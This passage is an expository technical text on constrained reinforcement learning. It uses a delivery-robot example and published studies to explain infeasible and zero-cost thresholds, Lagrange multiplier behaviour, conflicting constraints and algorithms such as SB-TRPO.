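Rare failures are also easy to miss. If one training run in ten produces a dangerous agent, there is a 59% chance that five runs will include none, and a 35% chance that ten will. The driving study used five seeds. To find out how bad the worst agents are, an operator has to train many agents and examine each one.

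The experiments are good evidence that the same threshold can be lenient in one task and severe in another, since the differences between tasks are large and two separate studies found them. They don't show how sharply a real robot's behaviour in a real town would change with the threshold, and running more seeds wouldn't fix this. A simulator that left out the delivery robot's footpath, for example, would give the wrong estimate however many times someone ran it.

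An operator with a good simulator can at least test thresholds near the one they intend to use. Each run in the study by Spoor and colleagues took about 23 hours on a single core, so five thresholds with ten seeds each would take about three days on a 16-core machine. A method that trains one policy for many thresholds would take less time.

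## Thresholds that no policy can meet

If an operator keeps lowering a threshold, eventually no policy can meet it. For the delivery robot's original three routes that happens only below zero, because the detour has no crossings. Suppose roadworks now add two crossings to every route, and the robot has to deliver on every trip:

| Route | Return per trip | Crossings per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 4 | 2 |
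| Footpath | 8 | 3 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 7 |

The least achievable cost is the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach. Here it is 2, because the detour has two crossings and no mixture of routes can average fewer. Every threshold below 2 is infeasible. A threshold of exactly 2 is feasible but not strictly feasible, since no policy has a cost below it. The same is true of a threshold of zero in a town with a crossing-free route, where the least achievable cost is zero.

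A threshold of 1 is infeasible only because the robot must deliver. If it could stay in its depot, with no crossings and zero return, the least achievable cost would be zero and the threshold would be feasible. The best policy would then take the footpath for one delivery in three and stay in the depot for the others, for an average return of about 2.67. The operator's customers might not accept this, since two in three deliveries would not be made.

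### Impossible, or just not learned

If an agent's cost is still above the threshold when training ends, there may be no policy that meets the threshold, or training may have failed to find one. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls these causes "improper constraint design" and "imperfect policy solving". An operator needs to know which one applies, because the first requires a different threshold and the second requires better training.

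Experiments often leave open whether any policy could meet a threshold. *OmniPiano* (2026) trained four simulated robot hands to play a piano piece with a limit on their motor power. The strictest limit was 4.32. Constrained Policy Optimization and another constrained algorithm, CUP, both still exceeded it on average after 5 million steps, with three seeds each. The limit might be too low for any policy to play the piece, or the hands might have needed more training. Hands that lay still would presumably use very little power, so a policy that plays nothing may well meet the limit.

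The obvious way to test whether any policy can meet a threshold is to remove the reward and train the agent only to minimize its cost. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do this. If the environment is small and fully known, an exact calculation gives the least achievable cost, and no policy can meet a threshold below it.

When the agent learns by trial and error, the test can show that a threshold is feasible but can't prove that it is infeasible. If the trained policy has a cost of 0.8, a threshold of 1 is feasible, apart from errors in measuring the cost. If the policy has a cost of 3, a threshold of 1 may still be feasible, for example if the robot never tried the detour. Repeated failures with more seeds and different algorithms are stronger evidence that the threshold is infeasible, but still not proof.

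The test also does not show whether the agent can do its job within the threshold. An agent that can avoid every cost by standing still will quickly learn to do so. The operator can prevent this by adding a minimum return to the cost-only problem or by making the task compulsory.

To prove that no policy can meet a threshold, the operator needs some fact about the environment, such as a map showing that every route to the customer enters the pedestrian zone twice. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of emergency braking. A car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres, so a car that starts 30 metres from an obstacle at that speed will hit the obstacle under every policy.

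The braking example also shows that the same limit can be feasible from one starting state and infeasible from another. A policy can meet a limit on the average over all starting states even if no policy can meet that limit from some of them. Ma and colleagues therefore apply the threshold to each starting state separately, and require safety only from states where some policy can achieve it.

### A multiplier that never settles

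The usual update for λ assumes that the policy will eventually meet the threshold. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), for example, describes increasing λ "until the constraint is satisfied". If the threshold is infeasible, this condition for stopping the increase is never met.

Suppose the operator sets d = 1 during the roadworks and uses a step size η of 0.2, starting from λ = 0. The robot takes the shortcut, which exceeds the threshold by 6, so λ rises to 1.2. The footpath is now best but exceeds the threshold by 2, so each update adds 0.4 and λ reaches 4 after seven more. Beyond 4, the robot takes the detour. The detour has the fewest crossings of any route, but it still exceeds the threshold by 1, so every further update adds 0.2. After another thousand updates, λ is above 200.

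Every policy exceeds the threshold by at least 1, so every update adds at least η to the multiplier λ. Once the detour is the best route, the best Lagrangian score is 4 − λ, which falls without limit as λ grows. There is therefore no optimal multiplier, and a crossing has no implied price at this threshold.

In theory, the reward can still break ties between equally safe routes. Suppose there is a second detour, also with two crossings but with a return of only 3. The robot should prefer the original. But when λ is 200, an error of 0.005 in the estimated number of crossings changes a route's score by 1, which is enough to cancel the difference in return. A learning agent's estimates are rarely that accurate, so in practice the reward has no influence.

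An impossible threshold may also stop a neural network from working properly. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a video-game character for 7.5 million steps under an impossible rule, that it must never touch the ground, and then for a final 2.5 million steps under a feasible one. The multiplier kept growing, the error in the agent's value estimates diverged, and its performance collapsed.

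The impossible rule stood in for a more common kind of rule, one that the agent can follow but takes a long time to learn. λ grows in the same way in both cases, so a large λ isn't proof that a threshold is infeasible. Ma and colleagues use a network that gives each starting state its own multiplier, and they prove that the multiplier goes to infinity in infeasible states. In practice the computed multiplier is always finite, so they treat any value above a chosen cut-off as infinite. If the agent learns slowly, the multiplier could pass that cut-off in a state where a safe policy exists.

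How fast λ grows is more informative than its size. For the robot, λ eventually grows by 0.2 per update. Dividing this by the step size gives 1, which is how much the threshold would have to rise for some policy to meet it. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves a general version of this for a method that uses a known model of the environment. When the constraints are infeasible, the method's internal variables diverge, but their change from one step to the next converges to the smallest shift in the constraints that would let some policy meet them. In a deep learning system, the same calculation gives only the gap between the threshold and the lowest cost the agent has learned to reach.

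### What software can do instead

#### Capping the multiplier

A programmer can stop λ from growing forever by capping it. While λ stays at the cap, the agent maximises reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, which is the method that constrained learning was meant to replace. The settings still list a threshold of 1, but it no longer affects training, and the designer may not notice this unless the software reports that λ is at its cap.

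The value of the cap then determines what the robot does. With a cap of 10, it takes the detour, which is the safest route available. With a cap of 3, it takes the footpath and makes an avoidable crossing on every trip. The operator may have chosen the cap just to keep the software stable, without considering how it would affect pedestrians.

A low cap on λ can also make the robot break a threshold it could have met. Before the roadworks, a threshold of 0.5 required a λ of 4. With a cap of 3, the robot would take the footpath every time and make twice as many crossings as the threshold allowed. An operator seeing this could easily conclude that the threshold was impossible to meet. A cap that worked before could also become too low if the rewards were doubled.

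*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second penalty, proportional to the square of the violation, and caps its coefficient at 5. Because the same coefficient sets the step size for the multiplier, the cap limits how fast the multiplier grows in an infeasible state, but not how large it can become.

#### Keeping the weights in proportion

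Roy and colleagues addressed this by making the weights on the reward and the rules add up to 1. A rule that the agent keeps breaking gets a larger share of the total, but no weight can exceed 1, and training remained stable under the impossible rule. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) also rescales the reward and cost together, for the same reason.

This prevents the numerical problem, but the reward still loses influence. A weight of 0.99 on cost and 0.01 on reward gives the same best policy as a penalty coefficient of 99, and the coefficient grows without limit as the weight on cost approaches 1. The robot would still end up on the detour, and the threshold would still be 1 crossing too low.

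#### Lowering cost and ignoring reward

At each update, Constrained Policy Optimization estimates whether a small change to the policy can meet the threshold. If none can, it takes what Achiam and colleagues call a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward.

This step is meant for a temporary problem, in which an approximation error has pushed the policy over a limit it can meet. If no policy can meet the threshold, the algorithm may never leave recovery, and the agent then learns only to minimise cost. The robot in this case learns to take the detour, and λ does not grow out of control. But because recovery ignores the reward, the algorithm does not favour the better of two detours with the same number of crossings. At a threshold of zero, even small violations can trigger recovery steps, so the reward may rarely influence the policy.

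Achiam and colleagues give the recovery step for a single constraint. If an agent is breaking several rules and a step that lowers one cost raises another, someone has to decide which cost to lower.

### Rules that conflict with each other

Sometimes a policy can meet either of two thresholds, but no policy can meet both. Suppose the roadworks are over, but parked cars now line the detour, and the operator also has a rule against scraping them. A trip by the detour involves two scrapes and no crossings, and a trip by the footpath involves one crossing and no scrapes. The operator allows an average of at most 0.2 crossings and 0.4 scrapes per trip.

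The robot can meet the limit on crossings by taking the detour on at least 80% of trips, or the limit on scrapes by taking it on at most 20%, but it can't do both. The shortcut doesn't help because it has even more crossings.

If each rule has its own λ, both multipliers grow forever, but the robot still settles into a pattern of switching routes whenever one route's penalty overtakes the other's. The penalties for the detour's two scrapes and the footpath's one crossing can stay roughly equal only if the crossing multiplier grows twice as fast as the scrape multiplier. Each multiplier grows in proportion to the excess over its threshold, so the excess in crossings has to be twice the excess in scrapes. This happens when the robot takes the detour on 32% of trips, averaging 0.68 crossings and 0.64 scrapes per trip.

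The thresholds therefore affect what the robot does even though it meets neither. If the operator tightens the limit on scrapes from 0.4 to zero, the robot takes the detour on only 16% of trips. Scrapes fall to 0.32 per trip and crossings rise to 0.84. An operator who tightened the scrape limit to protect parked cars would put pedestrians at greater risk without changing the limit on crossings.

Because the robot can't meet both limits, the units used to record scrapes can also determine which one it breaks. If the operator logs each scrape as 10 and sets the limit to 4, the robot takes the detour on about 20% of trips. It then makes almost exactly 0.4 scrapes per trip, but 0.8 crossings, which is four times the limit.

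#### When the conflict isn't real

An agent's failure to learn several rules together doesn't prove that the rules conflict. Roy and colleagues gave their character five rules, such as staying out of lava and keeping a marker in view. The character could reach its goal under any one rule. Under all five, it learned to obey the rules but never reached the goal.

They then added a sixth constraint, that the character must reach its goal in 99% of episodes. It learned to satisfy all six, so the original rules and the task were compatible. The character had previously settled on a safe but useless behaviour, and it couldn't move towards a better one without breaking some rules along the way. The extra constraint pushed it to break them temporarily during training. Adding such a constraint could make a different problem infeasible, though, because an agent that has to complete its task can no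 longer avoid costs by doing nothing.

### Choosing what gives way

When no policy can meet a threshold, a sensible fallback is to minimise the violation first, then maximise reward among the policies with the smallest violation. With one rule, this is fairly simple. The operator estimates the lowest achievable cost by training on cost alone, then trains again with the threshold set at that value, or slightly above it for leeway. In the town with roadworks, a threshold of 2 gives the detour, and a threshold of 2.1 lets the robot take the footpath on one trip in ten, for a return of 4.4. The operator can then knowingly accept at least two crossings per trip or suspend the service. Other methods loosen the threshold automatically and subtract a specified penalty for doing so.

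With several rules, "least violation" needs a definition. Different definitions give different answers to the conflict between crossings and scrapes:

| What the operator minimises | Trips by the detour | Crossings per trip | Scrapes per trip | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the two excesses | 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 7.2 |
| The sum of their squares | 32% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 6.72 |
| The larger of the two excesses | 40% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
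| Excess crossings first, then excess scrapes | 80% | 0.20 | 1.60 | 4.8 |

The top three definitions treat one crossing as comparable to one scrape, which few pedestrians would accept. Even a single definition may leave the operator with several answers. If the detour had only one scrape, moving a trip from one route to the other would add as much to one excess as it removed from the other, so every mixture with between 40% and 80% detours would have the same total excess. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) finds the same problem in predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead. Several plans can loosen the rules by the same minimum total but behave differently because they divide that total differently among the rules.

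Ranking the rules avoids the need for an exchange rate between them. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) does this for a method that plans individual movements. When two constraints conflict, the method satisfies the higher-ranked one at the expense of the other, and reversing the ranking reverses the outcome. The same paper found that a method without a ranking tended to satisfy the constraints by abandoning the task. It therefore makes progress on the task a constraint too, which the designer can rank above some rules and below others.

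Counting the rules that each policy meets is simpler, but policies may tie. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) ranks policies first by the number of constraints they meet, then by the main objective. The robot can meet either of its two rules but not both, so the count would be the same either way, and the return would determine whether it meets the rule about pedestrians or the one about parked cars.

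An agent that follows a ranking must also find out how many rules it can meet together. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests starting with the most important rule and adding the others one at a time, or using a binary search. With eight rules, adding them one at a time takes up to eight tests, while a binary search takes at most four. But each test is a training run, so both methods have the same weakness as training on cost alone. If the agent fails to learn a feasible combination, the procedure will drop a rule the agent could have followed.

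### Starting with an easier threshold

A feasible threshold can still hinder an agent from learning its task. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which an agent must cross a river to reach its goal. The shortest crossing takes five steps in cold water, and the limit is five. Constrained Policy Optimization and PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts λ gradually, both learned to stay at the starting point, so they met the limit but never reached the goal.

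Their method, CLiC, starts with a loose threshold and tightens it during training. In the simplest version, the threshold falls in a straight line:

d = p × d_final + (1 − p) × d_start,

where p is the share of training completed. With this schedule, both algorithms learned to cross the river.

A fixed schedule can also lead an agent to break a limit it could otherwise have met. In a second example, the final limit was one step in the water, and the agent could reach the goal safely by walking around the river. Both algorithms found this route when they trained with the final limit from the start, but with a fixed schedule both learned to break the limit. Presumably they had learned to cross the water while the limit was loose and kept doing so after it tightened.

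Shperberg and colleagues therefore added a version that tightens the threshold only when the agent's return and cost have levelled off and the cost is within the current limit. If the agent gets stuck above the limit, the method adds random noise to its actions so that it tries something new. With this version, agents trained with either algorithm learned to walk around the river in the second example.

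CLiC was also tested on three Safety Gym tasks with a wheeled robot, with five seeds for each setup. It relaxed the threshold only for the first 95% of the 10 million training steps. The responsive version increased the return by 40% to 900% compared with PPO-Lagrangian alone, and by 15% to 80% compared with Constrained Policy Optimization alone. The largest percentages probably reflect very low returns without CLiC. PPO-Lagrangian met the final threshold with or without CLiC, but Constrained Policy Optimization often exceeded it in both cases, so its higher returns with CLiC don't show better performance within the limit.

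No schedule can help with an impossible threshold. Suppose the lowest cost the robot can achieve during the roadworks is 2, and the operator lowers the threshold steadily from 7 to 1. The threshold passes 2 after five sixths of the training, and from then on every update raises λ, as it would have from the start with a fixed threshold of 1. The responsive version would stop lowering the threshold just below 2 and keep adding noise without finding a better route. The operator could at least use the threshold where it stopped as a rough estimate of the lowest achievable cost.

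## What happens at a zero threshold

On the delivery robot's original three routes, an operator who wants the rule never to be broken can set the threshold to zero, and the detour will meet it. But no policy can have a cost below zero, and some standard results and algorithms depend on some policy having a cost below the threshold.

### Why zero means never

A total cost that can't be negative averages zero only if it is zero in every episode, apart from episodes that have no chance of happening. If even one trip in a million had a crossing, the average would be at least 0.000001. In symbols, for C ≥ 0,

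E[C] = 0 if and only if P(C > 0) = 0.

This is almost-sure safety.

A zero threshold depends much less than a positive one on how the designer adds up costs. Discounting can shrink the cost of a late violation below a threshold of 0.01, but never to zero, so it still exceeds a threshold of zero. Counting each violation as 10 instead of 1 also doesn't change which policies meet a zero threshold.

The different kinds of limit also become equivalent. If the expected cost is zero, so are the probability of a violation, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes and the expected cost in every state the agent can reach. The robot can't make up for crossings at one depot by avoiding them at another.

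None of this holds if costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF.

### "Zero constraint violation" under a positive limit

Theorists often prove that an algorithm achieves "zero constraint violation", by which they usually mean that the policy's expected cost doesn't exceed its threshold, even if that threshold is above zero. A robot that averages 0.5 crossings per trip under a threshold of 0.5 has zero constraint violation in this sense.

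Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, test their algorithm on a queue with one server. One constraint is that 3 − 10a must average at least zero, where a is the chance of finishing with a customer in each time slot. This expression equals +1 when a is 0.2 and −1 when a is 0.4. A policy that chooses between these two values with equal probability meets the constraint exactly, although it exceeds the implied limit of 0.3 half the time.

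Learning from samples leaves some error, so an algorithm that aims for the limit may end up slightly over it. Bai and colleagues avoid this by aiming for a limit that is stricter by a margin κ. Their approach requires that some policy stay below the original limit by an amount φ, called the slack. With returns between 0 and 1, the margin lowers the best achievable return by at most κ/φ. The delivery robot could do the same at a threshold of 0.5 by aiming for 0.45, which would lower its return from 6 to 5.8. At a threshold of zero, it has no room for a margin because it can't aim for fewer than zero crossings.

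*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) also depends on slack. If the agent starts with a known policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, it can stay within the limit throughout learning with high probability. If it knows only that such a policy exists and what its cost is, the weaker goal is to keep the violation bounded.

An agent that learns only from a fixed set of past data needs slack. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, prove that without slack, every algorithm has some problem on which its policy can be expected to break the limit. Their lower bound on that violation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. Their proof uses scores that can be positive or negative, so it doesn't apply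 directly to a count of crossings.

### Why the multiplier has no upper limit

Theorists call strict feasibility Slater's condition. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) describes it as "mild in practice" because designers usually know of a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. That is reasonable for a threshold of 25, but the condition always fails when the threshold is zero.

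When d = 0, the detour has a Lagrangian score of 4, the footpath 8 − λ and the shortcut 10 − 5λ. The highest score falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 4 at λ = 4 and stays at 4 for all larger λ, so every λ ≥ 4 is optimal. The same happens in any problem where zero is feasible and at least one multiplier is optimal, because raising λ further lowers the scores of policies that break the rule and leaves the others unchanged. Only the smallest optimal multiplier, 4, equals the value of a first permitted crossing.

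With slack, the optimal multiplier can't be arbitrarily large. At λ*, no policy has a Lagrangian score above V(d). For a policy π̄ whose cost is below the threshold by ξ, rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (V(d) − J_r(π̄)) / ξ.

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) states the bound as a gap in return divided by slack. *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (2020) gives the related general result that, under Slater's condition, at least one optimal multiplier exists and the set of optimal multipliers is bounded.

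For the robot at d = 0.5, the detour has a slack of 0.5 and a return 2 below the best, so λ* is at most 4, which is also its exact value. A designer who doesn't know V(d) before training has to use the highest return that seems possible instead. If that is 10, the bound is 12 at d = 0.5 and 600 at d = 0.01. At d = 0, the detour has no slack, so its Lagrangian score is just its return, and comparing it with V(0) puts no limit on λ*.

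Some algorithms need this bound to run. Bai and colleagues show that their optimal multipliers add up to at most 2/φ, and they keep the learned multipliers within twice that total. The proof in the more recent *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) also relies on a finite bound on the optimal multiplier. At a zero threshold, the optimal multiplier can still be finite, as in the robot example, where it is 4, but the designer can no longer use the slack to bound it.

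Losing strict feasibility doesn't necessarily create a duality gap. The robot's best Lagrangian score has a minimum of 4, which equals V(0). Bai and colleagues note that with finitely many states and actions, the constrained problem is equivalent to a linear program. Linear programs with an optimal solution have no duality gap, even without slack. Dufour and Genadot (2019) assume Slater's condition for their own results in *A convex programming approach for discrete-time Markov decision processes*, but point out that several earlier treatments didn't require it.

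With infinitely many actions, there may be no finite optimal multiplier. Suppose the robot drives along the edge of the pedestrian zone and can add any extra speed x between 0 and 1. Its return is 4 + x and its expected number of crossings is x². For any penalty λ of at least 0.5, the best extra speed is 1/(2λ), which gives 1/(4λ²) crossings per trip. This is one crossing in 100 trips when λ is 5 and one in 10,000 when λ is 50, but it is never zero for any finite λ.

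### A multiplier that can only rise

At a threshold of zero, the usual update becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + ηJ_c).

Since J_c is never negative, λ never falls. This can work well. If the robot starts at λ = 0 with a step size of 0.2, it takes the shortcut once, and λ rises to 1. It then takes the footpath, which adds 0.2 per update until λ reaches 4, where the footpath and the detour tie. One more trip by the footpath raises λ to 4.2, and from then on the robot always takes the detour. At a threshold of 0.5, it alternated between the footpath and the detour indefinitely.

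With a threshold of zero, λ can't recover from a bad start. Suppose an untrained robot makes ten crossings per trip for its first 100 updates, which raises λ to 200. Once the robot keeps to the detour, λ would fall by 0.1 per update with a threshold of 0.5, but with a threshold of zero it stays at 200. This does no harm in theory, because every λ above 4 has the same best policy, but in practice the return has almost no influence when λ is 200, just as it did at an impossible threshold.

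In *SB-TRPO*, Dominik Wagner, Ankit Kanwar and Luke Ong say that this makes performance at a zero limit very sensitive to the initial value of λ. A small initial value may permit unsafe behaviour, while a large one may make the agent permanently overcautious.

If the agent never fully eliminates its violations, λ also keeps growing. In the example at the edge of the zone, a million updates with a step size of 0.2 bring λ to about 53, and the robot still crosses about once in 11,000 trips.

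*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) found that constrained methods failed to reach zero violations even with the cost limit set to zero. Its analysis suggests that the cost function was the problem, so the paper introduces a method that automatically searches for an extra cost to add to the original one. In the Safety Gym environments tested, agents with the extra cost finished training with no violations and performed about as well as agents trained without it. Because the learning algorithms were the same, agents may need a more informative cost function to learn to meet a threshold of zero.

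### When the best policy is to do nothing

Suppose the roadworks return, so every route enters the pedestrian zone, but the robot may stay in its depot. With a threshold of zero, the optimal policy is never to deliver anything.

Staying in the depot is the correct solution to the problem as posed, because the operator asked for no crossings and every other policy has some. A very small positive threshold hardly helps. At 0.01, the best policy takes the footpath, which now has three crossings, on one trip in 300 and otherwise stays in the depot. Its average return is about 0.027.

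The operator will notice that the robot isn't delivering, but a robot that had failed to learn the detour before the roadworks might look the same.

A threshold of zero can also rule out work that carries very little risk. If a wheel can slip on any trip, so that even the most careful delivery has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in the pedestrian zone, the threshold permits no deliveries. The operator may have meant that the robot must never choose to cross the zone, but a cost that counts every crossing includes accidental ones.

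#### Policies that never rule anything out

Many learning algorithms keep the agent exploring by using policies that give every available action some probability. Such a policy can't have a violation rate of exactly zero if one of those actions breaks the rule. A robot that makes 10,000 trips a year and still takes the footpath on one trip in 1,000 will take it ten times a year. The operator could deploy a version that always takes the most probable action, but that is a different policy and would need its own tests.

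In its exact form, Constrained Policy Optimization has a related limitation. It can make an unsafe action rarer at every update but can't remove it in any finite number of updates. This is because it restricts each update to a trust region, a set of policies close to the current one. It measures closeness by the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities, which is infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the old one sometimes took.

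### An algorithm designed for zero

Wagner and colleagues accept positive thresholds for costs such as wear or battery use. They argue that no amount of catastrophic failures is acceptable, and that setting a positive threshold for them confuses the problem specification with an algorithm setting. They report that the level of violation an agent needs to learn ranges from around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on speed-limit and circle tasks, and that it also depends on the algorithm and the neural network.

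This is a good argument against loosening a threshold until the agent learns something. It is a weaker argument against thresholds derived from the risk to people, such as those based on the HSE's figures, because they don't depend on what is easy for the agent to learn.

#### How Constrained Policy Optimization gets stuck

Wagner and colleagues use a tiny example to show how recovery steps, which ignore reward, can trap Constrained Policy Optimization in a poor policy. In the example, an agent can earn reward only by entering a second state, where one action is safe and the other incurs a cost. The best policy always enters and always takes the safe action.

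The agent begins by choosing at random in both states. It can lower its expected cost by entering less often or by choosing the safe action more often after entering. Entering more often would raise the expected cost and use up some of the change the trust region allows, so no recovery step does it. If the agent starts by entering half the time, it can never earn more than half of the best return, even though the safe action would let it enter every time at no cost.

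Their alternative, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), doesn't insist on the largest possible reduction in cost. At each update it works out the lowest cost c* that any policy in the trust region can reach, then chooses the policy in that region with the highest return, subject to

J_c(new) ≤ J_c(old) − β(J_c(old) − c*).

The safety bias β is a number between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 10, the lowest reachable cost is 6, and β is 0.75, then the new policy's cost can be at most 7. Setting β to 1 gives Constrained Policy Optimization, apart from how it breaks ties.

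For finite problems with exact updates, the cost provably converges to the lowest achievable value. If β is below 1, the return also converges to the best return available at that cost. The method therefore still has a sensible target when a zero threshold is infeasible.

The practical version calculates the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then blends them. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4. With β = 0.75, the blend has to lower the cost by 3 (0.75 × 4), so it gives the cost step a weight of five sixths. The only proven guarantees for this version are that a small enough step improves safety, and that it doesn't reduce the return if the two directions are compatible. Both guarantees assume exact gradients, which a learning agent doesn't have.

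#### Results at a threshold of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms, whose thresholds they set to 0, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Each run lasted 20 million steps, with five seeds per algorithm. They measured the share of episodes with no violation and the "safe reward", the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The table compares SB-TRPO with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts λ gradually.

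| Task | SB-TRPO: safe episodes | Safe reward | CPO: safe episodes | Safe reward | TRPO-Lagrangian: safe episodes | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car circles | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 | 81% | 11 |
| Simple robot pushes a box | 79% | 0.33 | 77% | −1.2 | 78% | −0.49 |
| Car pushes a box | 71% | 0.38 | 93% | −1.3 | 89% | −0.19 |
| Simple robot reaches goals | 68% | 1.6 | 86% | −1.3 | 79% | 0.09 |
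| Car reaches goals | 66% | 1.4 | 82% | −0.73 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Hopper under a speed limit | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 | 60% | 72 |
| Swimmer under a speed limit | 98% | 48 | 99% | −3.8 | 33% | 1.3 |

SB-TRPO almost eliminated violations in the circle task and the two speed-limit tasks while still earning a useful return. In the goal tasks, it broke the rules in about a third of episodes. Its average cost there was 18 per episode, not far below the usual benchmark limit of 25. Because only the episodes with violations had any cost, those episodes must have averaged more than 50.

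CPO was safer in the goal tasks, but its rewards were negative, which means it tended to move away from the goal. A robot that stood still would presumably have done better on both reward and cost, with a score of zero on each.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that SB-TRPO consistently combines strong performance with high safety. However, their comparison of the best safe reward includes any method with violations in at most half of its episodes, which is lenient when the threshold allows none. They also tried several values of β for SB-TRPO but left the other algorithms at their default settings, apart from the limit. They acknowledge that safety was well short of perfect on the harder tasks, attribute this partly to costs that occur too rarely to guide learning, and recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

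#### The same algorithms at a threshold of 15

They also retrained four of the other algorithms on four tasks with a threshold of 15. One was C-TRPO, a variant of CPO that tries to keep unsafe policies out of the trust region. Each cell shows its share of safe episodes and its safe reward, with SB-TRPO for comparison:

| Task | C-TRPO at 0 | C-TRPO at 15 | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car circles | 97%, 0.54 | 69%, 11 | 99%, 7.5 |
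| Simple robot pushes a box | 83%, −1.4 | 58%, 0.48 | 79%, 0.33 |
| Simple robot reaches goals | 88%, −2.2 | 66%, 1.2 | 68%, 1.6 |
| Swimmer under a speed limit | 97%, −18 | 1%, 0.05 | 98%, 48 |

According to Wagner and colleagues, the looser limit made the algorithms much less safe on the easier tasks without substantially improving their rewards. Safety did fall sharply, but the claim about rewards doesn't fit the circle task very well. C-TRPO's safe reward there rose from 0.54 to 11, and CPO's from 0.96 to 8.3. In the goal task, C-TRPO with a threshold of 15 did about as well as SB-TRPO, given how much the results varied between runs.

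The swimmer's result partly reflects how safety was measured. A robot that breaks the speed limit on 15 steps of every episode meets the threshold exactly but has no safe episodes, so its safe reward is zero however well it swims.

#### Choosing the safety bias

SB-TRPO has no cost threshold, but users still have to choose β. Wagner and colleagues tested values from 0.6 to 0.9 and found that higher values increased safety and reduced reward, with a nearly linear trade-off. In theory, every β below 1 eventually leads to the same result, so the trade-off comes from finite training and approximation.

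They set β to 0.75 for every task and consider the method fairly insensitive to the choice. But the same value can give quite different levels of safety. In the car's goal task, 66% of episodes were safe at β = 0.75 in their main version, compared with 40% in a version that estimated the value of actions differently. Increasing β to 0.8 in the second version raised this to 62%. They had criticised positive thresholds for depending on the algorithm, and β has a similar problem. It is also harder to interpret than a threshold, because 0.75 doesn't correspond to any number of violations.

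### Zero or a small positive threshold

For the delivery robot's original routes, a threshold of zero is clearly better than 0.01 if crossings are dangerous. The higher threshold raises the return only from 4 to 4.04 and permits 100 crossings a year. With a threshold of zero, the operator also doesn't have to estimate how often a crossing kills someone, and anyone who sees the robot in the pedestrian zone knows it has broken the rule.

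The case for a positive threshold is stronger when violations depend partly on chance. An operator can reasonably demand that a robot never choose a route through the zone. But if the operator demands that it never collide with anyone, the only policy that complies may be to stay in the depot, because a pedestrian may step in front of a moving robot. A positive threshold at least requires the operator to state how much collision risk is acceptable.

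A positive threshold also makes the mathematics easier. It restores strict feasibility if the robot has a policy with no crossings, and it lets λ fall after an overshoot. But an agent trained with a threshold of 0.01 will break the rule up to that limit if doing so raises its return. A positive threshold is therefore a poor choice for training an agent that must never break the rule.

It makes more sense to train with a stricter threshold than the one used in testing. An operator who can tolerate 0.01 crossings per trip could train the robot with a threshold of zero, which leaves a margin for error. The operator would then test the trained robot against 0.01, because no number of clean trips can show that the true rate is zero. If the robot makes 10,000 trips without a crossing, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.0003 per trip.

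### Building "never" into the problem

A rule can be absolute without a threshold of zero. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a formulation in which the cost at every step must stay at or below a limit ξ with probability one:

P(c(s, a) ≤ ξ) = 1 at every step.

If the cost is the robot's speed, ξ could be 10 kilometres per hour. The robot may drive at 9 but never at 11, even if it drives slowly elsewhere. Some researchers also apply this constraint during learning, for uses such as planetary exploration and medical treatment.

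Reachability constraints also limit the worst moment of an episode instead of the total. The designer might measure how far the robot is inside the pedestrian zone, with negative values outside it, and require the highest value in the episode to be at most zero. A robot that stays two metres away scores −2, so strict feasibility can hold again, and the agent can learn from near misses. The algorithm also has to exclude states from which a violation is unavoidable, as in the emergency braking example.

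Another approach, state augmentation, adds the agent's remaining allowance to the state. In one such method, Sauté RL, a large penalty replaces the reward once the allowance runs out. With an allowance of three crossings, the robot can make three on a trip but has a strong reason to avoid a fourth, even if its previous trips had none. With an allowance of zero, the penalty starts at the first crossing. The theoretical guarantee requires an infinite penalty, so in practice the designer still has to choose a number large enough to deter the agent.

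A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that it predicts will be unsafe. It therefore works even if the policy gives every action some probability. Wagner and colleagues note that shields typically need an accurate model of the environment and can take a lot of computation. For the delivery robot, a map of the pedestrian zone and a reliable position sensor might be enough. But if the town extends the zone and nobody updates the map, the shield will let the robot drive through the new part.

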